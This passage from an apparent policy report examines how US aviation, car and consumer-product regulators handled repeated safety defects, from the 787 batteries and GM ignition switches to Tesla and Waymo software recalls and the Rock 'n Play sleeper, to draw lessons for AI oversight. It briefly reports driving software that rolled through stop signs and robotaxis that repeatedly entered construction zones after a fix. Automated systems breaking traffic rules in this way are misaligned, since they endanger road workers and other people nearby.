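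It is too early to know whether the wider changes will last. The FAA used flight data to look for similar conflicts at other airports, but its published analysis left out Washington. In January 2026 the FAA told the NTSB that it had since studied Washington's airspace and changed more routes there, but it had not yet handed over the study. It also planned to replace its separate safety systems with a single one. The NTSB made 50 recommendations to the FAA, the army and others, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Collision* (2026), but it cannot compel any of them to comply.

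### The 787 and what made early action possible

The FAA acted much sooner on the Boeing 787. On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The FAA announced a review but said the plane was safe. Nine days later, another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight and forced an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded all US 787s that day, even though nobody had died and the cause of the failures was still unknown. The planes stayed grounded until it approved a redesigned battery system in April.

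The FAA grounded the 787 without knowing what had caused its battery fires, and it later let the plane fly again with a battery enclosure meant to contain a fire whatever its cause. This weakens the argument that the FAA needed to know the root cause of the Lion Air crash before it could ground the 737 MAX.

The FAA acted quickly partly because the failures clearly contradicted what Boeing had told it. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two had failed in fewer than 100,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000. The close approaches at Washington contradicted no such prediction, because nobody had stated how many were acceptable.

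Grounding the 787 was also relatively cheap. Only about 50 were in service worldwide, six with an American airline, and the two Japanese airlines that flew almost half of the fleet had already stopped using theirs. The 737 MAX fleet had 387 planes in service by the time of the second crash. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, since the FAA grounded 171 planes the day after the door plug blew out. By then it had also learned from the 737 MAX crashes how much harm a delay could do.

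Another difference between the cases is whether the FAA could rely on a person to prevent the failure, or blame one afterward. It couldn't expect a pilot to stop a battery from overheating or keep a door plug in place. But it did expect cargo handlers to close the DC-10's door properly, pilots to overcome MCAS, and helicopter crews near Washington to see and avoid jets. When one of them failed, the accident or near miss could look like an individual mistake that better training would prevent. AI developers could misjudge failures in the same way if they rely on users to approve each of an agent's actions and then blame them for approving the wrong one.

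These explanations are plausible, but six cases are too few to distinguish between them. Early action solved only part of the problem. In 2014 the NTSB finished investigating the Boston fire and found inadequate testing, lax FAA oversight and flawed technical assumptions. The House Transportation Committee's staff later saw striking parallels with the 737 MAX. The FAA had made Boeing contain the battery fires, but its own oversight still had many of the same weaknesses when it certified the 737 MAX in 2017.

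## How car safety regulators handled repeated defects

American carmakers certify their own cars, whereas the FAA must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. NHTSA therefore usually learns about a dangerous car design from complaints and crashes after the cars have been sold. It can order a recall if it proves a safety defect exists.

This makes the regulator unusually dependent on what companies and drivers report. After the Firestone tyre scandal of 2000, Congress made carmakers report much more, but General Motors still took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. Companies can now carry out recalls of driving software overnight, without seeing the car.

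### Firestone tyres on the Ford Explorer

In the 1990s some Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers lost their tread at speed. The outer steel belt peeled away from the belt beneath it, and drivers could lose control. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) dates the first American claim against Firestone over such a crash to October 1993, and the first fatal crash reported to the company to April 1995.

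Ford began receiving complaints from Saudi Arabia and nearby countries in July 1997. It later offered owners in the Middle East, South-East Asia and South America free tyres from other manufacturers. Ford did not tell NHTSA until the summer of 2000, though American law did not then require it to.

The two companies also looked for the fault in the United States. They collected 243 tyres from 63 vehicles in the south-west but cut open only seven. The belts had begun to separate in six of them. Firestone still told Ford in April 2000 that the tyres had "performed as expected". NHTSA later found far worse cracks in these tyres than in rival ones, though some separation might be normal in a worn tyre. NASA had made the same mistake as Firestone when it accepted damage to its booster seals.

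Ford was about to close its inquiry when NHTSA opened its own in May 2000. NHTSA then knew of 90 reports and four deaths. By September, associated deaths had reached 103, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002). New crashes in those four months cannot explain most of the increase, so many people must have known about earlier deaths without telling NHTSA.

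Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres in August 2000, three months after the investigation opened but almost seven years after the first claim. It estimated that only 6.5 million were still in use. The rest had presumably worn out, so the recall came too late for most of the tyres.

Firestone had already changed the design in early 1998 by thickening a strip of rubber that helps stop the belts separating. It called this "continuous improvement" and left the older tyres on the road. The company may have believed that description, but quietly improving new tyres did not help people who owned the older ones.

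In October 2000 Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. Rules made under the Act require manufacturers to send NHTSA regular "early warning" reports on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints, and to report recalls abroad. Congress also nearly doubled the budget of NHTSA's defects office, to $16.1 million.

However, NHTSA had not made good use of the reports it already had. In one case the inspector general described, the office received six complaints in four months about airbags that failed to deploy in a 1998 sedan. Its analysts recommended an investigation, but the investigators did not open one, even after the number of complaints reached 24. More reports were unlikely to help much if the office handled them the same way.

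### Why years of reports did not expose GM's ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other GM cars turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of position, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

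NHTSA had been receiving information about the fault since 2003. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) counts about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports that GM submitted on the affected models. Consumers also sent 9,266 complaints. Many of these concerned other problems, but some described the fault directly. In 2005 a Cobalt owner told NHTSA that her car had switched off three times while she was driving, and that a service manager had turned the switch with his knee.

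NHTSA received the information under the TREAD Act but failed to put it together. GM filed similar accounts of the switch under "engine", "electrical" and "steering", and NHTSA's own contractors filed one complaint under "headlights". NHTSA gave manufacturers little guidance on which category to use. It had never used its power to inspect their records, and the head of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system". Some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" and used phrases such as "strange odor".

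One employee did the first review of all consumer complaints, about 330 a day in 2014, and spent roughly half his time on other work. If he worked eight hours a day, he had about 44 seconds per complaint. In 2002 the inspector general had calculated that reviewers had about 12 minutes per complaint. The employee set aside about 90% of complaints, with no guarantee that anyone would look at them again.

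NHTSA came closest to finding the fault in 2007. A Wisconsin state trooper had investigated a fatal Cobalt crash and concluded that the ignition switch had probably turned off the airbags. Two NHTSA employees reviewed his report but did not record that conclusion. That September a colleague proposed investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal, partly because an investigator had found that other cars had similar rates of airbag complaints.

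Comparing the car's number of airbag failures with the average was reasonable, but it could not show whether the failures had one cause that the maker could easily remove. Staff also misunderstood when the airbags should have deployed. The panel asked for someone to monitor the problem, but the person assigned to it left in 2008 and nobody took over.

The Cobalt did stand out later in the early-warning data. In a 2011 analysis of 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, it ranked second for incidents with injuries and fourth for fatal incidents. In 2012, GM began sending documents in a newer file format that NHTSA's software could not read. NHTSA staff reviewed only one of 13 reports that may have described the fault, and did not notice the file-format problem until after the recall.

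The inspector general did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it should have. In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle federal criminal charges that it had concealed the defect from NHTSA and misled consumers. A better-run defects office might have found the faulty switch years earlier, but GM had also withheld information from it.

### What the Valukas report found at GM

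GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall took so long. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification. Other engineers knew from the start that the cars could stall but did not consider this a safety issue. They had not realised that the airbags would fail too.

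This classification let several committees debate whether a repair was worth the money. In February 2005 GM warned dealers that the engine might stall, and suggested that customers remove unnecessary items from their key rings. It did not warn customers directly, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). The next month engineers presented two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

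Employees had names for the way such proposals failed. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others to indicate that those others were responsible. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes the report's conclusion that everyone had responsibility for the problem but "nobody took responsibility".

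Much of this resembles normalisation of deviance. GM accepted a part that did not meet its specification, gave the resulting stalls a harmless-sounding label and grew used to them. But MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that GM also left the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers because it was a "hot" word that might suggest a safety problem. This suggests that GM had not entirely got used to the fault.

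The role of cost is harder to judge. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the report had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Yet GM had rejected repairs as too expensive. Both could be true if the people considering the cost thought the problem was a nuisance rather than a safety defect.

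The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed this. It called the report in effect a corporate defence against criminal charges, and wrote that Valukas had left out documents in which senior managers treated stalling as a safety defect. The objection deserves serious attention because GM commissioned the report, although Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and its findings were unflattering to the company.

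GM also repaired new cars without recalling the old ones, as Firestone had. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger version but kept the same part number. Investigators spent years wondering why later cars had fewer accidents. GM staff did not learn why until 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the old and new switches apart and compared them. A decade of compulsory reports had not revealed the change, and GM still took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

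### Higher fines and slow investigations

In May 2014 GM agreed to pay NHTSA $35 million, the largest fine the law then allowed for a related series of violations. Congress has raised this cap several times. The last column below shows each maximum fine per car, based on the 8.7 million cars GM recalled.

| Law | Maximum fine | Per recalled GM car |
|---|---|---|
| Before the TREAD Act | $925,000 | $0.11 |
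| TREAD Act, 2000 | $15 million | $1.72 |
| Transport law of 2012 | $35 million | $4.02 |
| Transport law of 2015 | $105 million | $12.07 |

If GM had expected only the $35 million fine, it would have profited from any delay that saved more than about $4 a car. The criminal settlement came to about $103 a car, and victims' claims cost GM hundreds of millions of dollars more. Courts and prosecutors therefore put much more financial pressure on GM than its safety regulator could. The 2015 increase in the cap on fines narrowed this gap but did not close it, and inflation adjustments had raised the cap above $130 million by 2025.

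NHTSA, which had relied on an honour system, also began using fines to enforce its reporting rules. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million, partly for failing to report about 1,700 claims of death and injury.

NHTSA's own reforms were less convincing. After an audit in 2011, the agency wrote a training plan for its investigators, but the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had not carried it out. The defects office then reorganised and grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but it opened about the same number of investigations each year.

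Those investigations were also slow. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, in 120 days. In a sample from 2018 and 2019, the average was 617 days, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). Across all types of investigation, 26 of 27 missed their targets. So did seven of eight from 2021, after NHTSA had introduced new procedures. Staff and managers attributed the delays partly to putting cooperative relationships with manufacturers first.

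The number of investigations understates NHTSA's influence. In 2019 it opened only 88 investigations but oversaw 966 recalls, which manufacturers often started after discussions with the agency. Carmakers seem to learn more from recalls they start themselves, so this informal pressure may work better than a formal order, provided NHTSA notices a fault early enough to raise it with the manufacturer.

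### Tesla's recalls and investigations

An ordinary recall only helps owners who bring their cars in. NHTSA had the authority to check how many did but was not using it, according to Safe Home Alabama's *OIG Report on NHTSA Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls*, a summary of another audit. A software recall avoids much of this problem because the manufacturer can send the repair to nearly every car over the internet.

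NHTSA has acted on a defect before any known injuries. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must supervise it. In October 2020, Tesla added a feature that let cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour if they detected nobody nearby. In January 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to recall nearly 54,000 cars and disable the feature, although it knew of no crashes or injuries the feature had caused.

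Tesla had designed the rolling stops, so they were not AI misbehaviour in the strict sense, but they did break a rule. About 15 months after the feature appeared, NHTSA enforced that rule as written, even though many human drivers also ignore it.

NHTSA took much longer to act on Autopilot, Tesla's older system for steering and controlling speed. A driver using Autopilot died in Florida in May 2016, and NHTSA closed its inquiry the following January without finding a defect. It opened another in August 2021 after Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and added stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis.

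More than seven years had passed since the Florida crash. NHTSA eventually decided that a manufacturer should expect drivers to be inattentive and design for it, even though those drivers, like the DC-10's cargo handlers, were easy to blame. In April 2024 it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had played a part. It also began examining whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued and drivers could easily reverse part of the repair.

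In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving in 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened an inquiry into the software in 2.88 million cars over reports that they ran red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) puts the initial evidence at 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Both investigations began as preliminary evaluations, which can lead to a recall but do not restrict the software while they continue.

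On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and so no driver who could be held responsible. The same day NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit is examining, among other things, how many of those standards Tesla had decided did not apply.

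In October NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes. The agency has to answer such petitions, so the review does not mean it has found a fault, but the process lets it examine a complaint without waiting for a crash.

Early reports can also wrongly blame software. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). A regulator that restricted the software when the crash was first reported would have acted on wrong information.

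### The crash-reporting order and its amendment

Since June 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, whether driverless or supervised by a driver, was in use during the 30 seconds before impact. The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and made operators of driverless cars report minor ones monthly.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash involving a supervised system merely because the car was towed, and the monthly reports on driverless cars leave out crashes that caused less than about $1,000 of damage. NHTSA said the changes would remove unnecessary burdens.

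The longer deadline probably does little harm, because investigations take months anyway. The narrower coverage matters more, since minor crashes can reveal a fault before it kills someone. But a regulator that once spent less than a minute on each complaint might reasonably want fewer, better reports. Late reporting is another problem. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla for submitting some reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection.

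Both versions of the order apply only to crashes, which leaves a large gap. If a robotaxi drives through a crew of road workers without hitting anyone, the company does not have to report it. The early-warning system for driving software therefore leaves out many near misses, from which a regulator could learn before anyone is hurt.

### Cruise and Waymo in California

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars in the state, and the DMV can suspend or restrict that permit. It has used this power, which NHTSA lacks, against the two largest robotaxi companies, for quite different reasons.

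Cruise, which GM owned, drew complaints throughout the summer of 2023 for blocking fire crews in San Francisco. After one of its cars collided with a fire engine in August, the DMV asked it to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by leaving out the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video, and that employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it.

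Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines to federal and state authorities and admitted filing a false report with NHTSA. The fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. Losing its permits did much more damage, because Cruise had to stop its driverless service and lost the public's trust. Its chief executive resigned within weeks, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

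On 18 May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways without hurting anyone. The company accepted restrictions, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to correct the fault. But on 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

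On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" from "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. Waymo pointed out that the incidents at the Route 101 site had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). It then paused freeway rides in every other market (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

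Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. If the analysis is right, a ban that moves passengers into ordinary cars could cause more injuries than it prevents.

This is a serious objection, but the comparison comes from Waymo and covers all its driving, not just freeway construction zones. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over a given distance and Waymo had 18. If the construction-zone fault caused two more, Waymo would still be 80% below the human figure. The overall average can therefore look excellent while some people, such as road workers, face a danger the company already knows about.

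The DMV's response was also narrow. It let Waymo keep operating on city streets, whereas Cruise had lost all its driverless service. The difference makes sense if a regulator wants companies to report honestly, because Cruise had injured someone and left out an important fact, while the DMV did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything.

### Whether early software recalls enforce a standard

Software recalls let regulators enforce a standard before anyone gets hurt. They also create a public record of each fault, so officials can recognise it if it returns. Firestone and GM left no such record when they quietly improved their products.

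A software recall may cost very little. Ford had to consider spending perhaps $30 million to recall the Pinto, whereas Tesla could use an update to disable the feature that let its cars roll through stop signs. A cheap repair gives a company less reason to delay a recall, but also less reason to test properly before release. If the worst likely result is another update, a company may save money by releasing the software and letting the public find the faults.

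Several faults have returned or continued after a recall:

| Recall | Fault | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, January 2022 | Rolling through stop signs | Tesla recalled the software again in February 2023, partly because cars could still enter junctions without stopping fully |
| Tesla, December 2023 | Too few safeguards against inattentive drivers | Crashes continued, and NHTSA began checking the repair in April 2024 |
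| Waymo, December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | NHTSA and federal crash investigators continued their inquiries |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Three cars entered another closure in November |

These recalls attracted attention because of what followed them, so they don't show how often software repairs fail. Many other repairs probably worked and never made the news. A fault can also recur without carelessness. Construction zones vary, so a repair that handles one layout of cones may not handle another.

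These cases show that regulators should not treat the release of an update as proof of a repair. Regulators can check whether a car has a new airbag inflator, but a company can install a software update on every car without knowing how the software will behave in the next unusual situation. Both are called recalls, which can make them seem equally final. To confirm that an update worked, regulators would need to see test results for the specific fault and then watch for it on the road.

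The response to a second failure is probably the best sign of whether recalls enforce a standard. If the company just issues another update, repeated failure has become a normal part of the product's development. NHTSA responded to the continuing Autopilot crashes with another investigation, during which Tesla could keep selling the feature. California took Waymo off the freeways until the company can show that its corrections work, so the second failure had far more serious consequences for Waymo than the first.

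## How consumer product regulators handled repeated injuries

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees thousands of types of household product, including toys and treadmills. If a company refuses to recall a product, the CPSC has to win an administrative case or, when the danger is imminent, go to federal court. The law also restricts what the agency may tell the public about a named product. A company can therefore keep selling a dangerous product while only it and the agency know how many people have been hurt.

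### What section 6(b) restricts

The restriction is in section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972. It covers any information from which the public could readily identify a manufacturer, as a fact sheet from the CPSC explains. Before publishing such information, the agency must normally:

- send the company a summary at least 15 days in advance and consider its comments
- take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair
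- give at least five more days' notice if it decides to publish over the company's objection.

The company can then ask a court to block publication. According to a fact sheet from the law firm Mintz (2020), such lawsuits are very rare and the agency can shorten the notice periods when public health and safety require it.

Companies must tell the CPSC when they have information suggesting that a product is dangerously defective, and section 6(b) protects these reports even more strongly. The agency may publish them only if it has sued the company, accepted its plan to correct the problem, obtained its permission or formally found that public health and safety requires publication. According to a CPSC proposal in the Federal Register, the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that section 6(b) also covers disclosures made in response to freedom of information requests, so journalists cannot use these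 requests to avoid the restriction.

There are reasonable arguments for some restriction on disclosure. Early reports can be wrong about the cause, as they were when a Tesla hit a house in Texas, and a false alarm could ruin a sound product. Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to report, as it does with pilots. But NASA's aviation scheme withholds the reporter's identity and publishes the hazard, whereas section 6(b) can keep the product's name, the information parents most need, from the public.

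*Delay and Secrecy* (2019), a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that the process delays critical safety information. The delay matters most when injuries are rare and scattered. If 30 babies die in the same product over several years, each family and local doctor will probably know of only one death.

### Lead paint and the 2008 Act

In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys that contained too much lead, which can damage a child's brain. RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden railway toys in June. Mattel's subsidiary Fisher-Price recalled about 967,000 toys on 2 August, roughly a month after Mattel learned of the problem. The United States had banned lead paint on toys in 1978, and laboratory tests could detect it before a child fell ill.

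Congress responded in August 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. The Act required makers and importers of children's products to have an independent laboratory test the products against the relevant safety rules, and to certify that they had passed. It cut the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90. It raised the maximum penalty from $8,000 to $100,000 for one violation, and from $1.825 million to $15 million for a related series. It also shortened the notice period under section 6(b) from 30 days to 15 and led to a public database of complaints, SaferProducts.gov.

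Enforcement began slowly. The CPSC suspended many of the testing requirements in early 2009 and did not enforce independent testing for lead in the products themselves, rather than in their paint, until the end of 2011. In June 2009 Mattel and Fisher-Price agreed to pay $2.3 million over lead paint on toys they had imported before the higher penalties applied.

Compulsory testing is also limited because a laboratory can only check a product against an existing rule, and more enforcement cannot change that. Four months after that settlement, Fisher-Price began selling a new kind of baby bed that no such rule covered.

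### Ten years of the Rock 'n Play

The Rock 'n Play Sleeper held a baby at a 30-degree angle, although paediatricians recommended a firm, flat surface. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, found that Fisher-Price did not have to show the CPSC that this angle was safe.

Before the launch, Fisher-Price's own safety committee said three times that the baby's position needed research, but the company never completed it. The company consulted one doctor, who was not a paediatrician, and tested the sleeper at home with 62 babies. Its head of product safety later told investigators that "you don't see research saying things are safe". As at NASA, anyone who thought the product was dangerous had to prove it.

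In 2010 the CPSC proposed limiting the angle of infant sleep products to five degrees. Fisher-Price objected, and the agency exempted inclined sleepers, leaving them to ASTM International, a private body that writes voluntary standards. A Fisher-Price engineer led the committee responsible. The standard ASTM published in 2015 allowed angles of up to 30 degrees, the angle of Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play sleeper.

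Foreign regulators were less accommodating. In 2010, Australia's regulator told Fisher-Price that promoting the product for sleep contradicted accepted advice. Canada's regulator insisted that the company call it a "soother" instead of a "sleeper". Fisher-Price then surveyed 327 expectant mothers, found that "sleeper" attracted more buyers, and stopped selling the product in Canada. The company had researched how the name affected sales but not how the angle affected breathing. On the third view, we would expect this from a company under little legal pressure.

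In October 2012 a mother told Fisher-Price that her two-month-old son had stopped breathing in the sleeper and had recovered after she picked him up. That December the company learned of a death. In 2013 a paediatrician warned the company that the sleeper was unsafe for routine sleep, and the company replied that it met all applicable standards.

By February 2018 Fisher-Price had told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about 14 infant deaths linked to its Rock 'n Play inclined sleeper, and the agency had counted 17. "Holy cow! We need to discuss this," one official wrote. That May the CPSC warned parents that babies had died in inclined sleepers and urged them to use the restraints, but it did not name the Rock 'n Play or Fisher-Price.

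### Whether section 6(b) caused the delay

Fisher-Price argued that its Rock 'n Play sleeper had not necessarily caused the deaths that occurred in it, since some of the babies had extra bedding or medical conditions. Its consultants calculated that babies were less likely to die in the sleeper than in a cot. The CPSC rejected the comparison, partly because the consultants had relied on sales to estimate how many cots were in use. This greatly underestimated the number, since families pass cots on to one another.

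In an invented example, there are 300 deaths in cots and companies have recently sold 10 million cots. Dividing deaths by sales gives 30 deaths per million. But if families are using 30 million cots, the true rate is 10 per million. A sleeper with 20 deaths per million would look safer than a cot based on sales, even though its death rate is twice as high.

The CPSC decided it needed better evidence and commissioned a study of how babies move and breathe on inclined surfaces. The study cost $248,000, less than 1% of the Rock 'n Play's worldwide sales in 2017.

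While that study was under way, the CPSC accidentally sent the magazine Consumer Reports injury data that still named companies and products. The agency asked the magazine to destroy the data. Consumer Reports refused and linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play. On 1 April 2019, the day the magazine asked the CPSC for comment, the agency gave Fisher-Price 24 hours to respond to a planned public warning. It issued the warning on 5 April. Fisher-Price first offered existing owners only a new warning label, but the CPSC wanted a refund option, and on 12 April the company recalled all 4.7 million sleepers.

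The House Committee on Oversight and Reform suggested that the product might still have been on sale if not for the agency's accidental leak. This is speculative, because the CPSC's head of compliance said that the study's early results and reports of further deaths had also prompted the warning. But the committee found that neither the company nor the agency had been planning a recall, so the leak probably made the recall happen sooner.

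Section 6(b) explains only part of the delay. The CPSC could have made a public health finding in 2018, as it did the next year, but it did not think it had enough evidence. The committee says the agency knew of injuries and deaths as early as 2012, and Section 6(b) does not explain why it waited until 2018 to raise concerns with Fisher-Price. NHTSA had no such restriction on disclosure, and it still overlooked GM's ignition switch in thousands of early-warning reports.

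The recall did not reach everyone. In a survey of 376 childcare centres published a year later, one in ten of those caring for babies under one said they still used inclined sleepers. The known death toll also rose. In a letter to Mattel, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2021) cited 97 deaths that a company executive had identified at a hearing, about three times the number announced with the recall.

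In June 2021 the CPSC approved a rule limiting infant sleep products to an angle of 10 degrees. In May 2022, 12 years after the agency first proposed a limit, Congress went further with the Safe Sleep for Babies Act, which banned steeper sleepers and padded cot bumpers.

### The Peloton Tread+

Peloton's Tread+ treadmill could pull a child, a pet or an object under its rear end. The company began receiving reports of this in December 2018. In March 2021, Peloton announced that a child had died, and the CPSC opened an investigation.

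On 17 April the agency told families with young children to stop using the treadmill immediately. It knew of 39 incidents and had formally found that public health and safety required a quick warning, which allowed it to act over Peloton's objection. Section 6(b) still required it to include the company's side, so it called the Tread+ dangerous and quoted Peloton calling the warning "inaccurate and misleading" in the same press release. Peloton (2021) separately told customers there was no reason to stop using the machine if they followed the safety instructions.

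Peloton's shares fell 10% on the next trading day, Wahba (2021) reported in *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up*. On 5 May the company recalled about 125,000 treadmills and offered full refunds, according to CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021). Peloton's chief executive apologised for the company's initial response to the recall request.

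Peloton later agreed to pay $19,065,000. CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023) states that by the time the company reported the problem, it had received more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the treadmill. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023) divides the sum into the legal maximum of $16.025 million for reporting late and $3.04 million for distributing recalled treadmills.

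Peloton's penalty for late reporting came to about $128 for each treadmill sold, or 3% of the price. Its penalty for sending out machines after the recall came to $80,000 per machine, because there were only 38 of them. At those rates, a company would struggle to profit from ignoring a recall but might still profit from delaying one.

Penalties were also hard for firms to predict from past cases. *Peloton to Pay $19M for Recall Failures* reports that CPSC commissioner Peter Feldman contrasted the settlement with the $7.5 million that Vornado Air had paid six months earlier. Vornado's case also involved deaths and a similar number of incidents, and the company was a repeat offender.

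### How delay varied with what the public could see

| Product | First known report to the company | First public warning naming the product | Recall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-Price toys with lead paint | July 2007 | 2 August 2007 | 2 August 2007 | About a month |
| Rock 'n Play | October 2012 | 5 April 2019 | 12 April 2019 | 6½ years |
| Peloton Tread+ | December 2018 | 18 March 2021, by Peloton | 5 May 2021 | 2 years and 5 months |

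For both the sleeper and the treadmill, nearly all the delay came before a public warning named the product. The Rock 'n Play recall came a week after that warning, and the Tread+ recall came 18 days after the CPSC's warning. Publicity probably helped, since it also improved workplace safety in Johnson's study of OSHA press releases.

However, the agency tends to publish a warning when its evidence is already strong, so some of these recalls might have happened without one. The faults also differed in how easy they were to prove. A laboratory can measure lead and a video can show a treadmill pulling in a child, but a baby found dead in bed may have died of any of many causes.

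### The agency in 2025 and 2026

President Trump dismissed the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. A judge reinstated them, but an appeals court upheld the dismissals, and the judge closed the case on 30 November 2026, according to *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, 2026).

Another commissioner left in August 2025, after he and Feldman had voted to give the chairman almost all of the commission's powers. Feldman then ran the agency as acting chairman without a quorum. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* notes that no court had ruled on whether this was legal. Two new commissioners restored the quorum on 8 September 2026.

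The administration also proposed moving the CPSC's work into the health department with 459 staff, down from 569 in the 2023 financial year, ConsumerAffairs reported. The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) found that a hiring freeze had stopped the agency from replacing its only internal control auditor, and that some key policies were more than 20 years old. But the inspector general credited the new leadership with acting on staff misconduct that its predecessors had neglected.

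Despite these problems, the CPSC has been issuing more recalls and warnings. It counted a record 542 in 2025, up 32% from the year before. LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026) reports that between 2021 and 2025, annual recalls rose by nearly 93% and warnings issued without a company's agreement rose by more than 700%. Section 6(b) has evidently become less of an obstacle to warning the public when the agency is willing to declare a danger urgent.

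These totals do not show that products became safer. The CPSC issues a warning on its own when a company will not act voluntarily, so owners may learn of a danger without getting a refund or a repair. The increase could mean that the agency has become stricter, that more sellers ignore it, or both. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that some former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever.

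There is better evidence that the CPSC enforces the stricter penalties. It has imposed penalties above $15 million for late reporting at least five times since 2023, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance*. LexBlog says that settlements have become less frequent but larger, and that the agency now intends to check every recall for late reporting.

Enforcement of the testing rules is harder to judge. Ellis (2026) reports in *CPSC Escalates Enforcement in 2026* that the CPSC began a national campaign against counterfeit safety labels and certification marks in May 2026. Some sellers were apparently using fake marks to sell products that broke the rules, and stricter testing requirements do little to stop sellers who never have their products tested.

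## How governments have responded to AI misbehaviour

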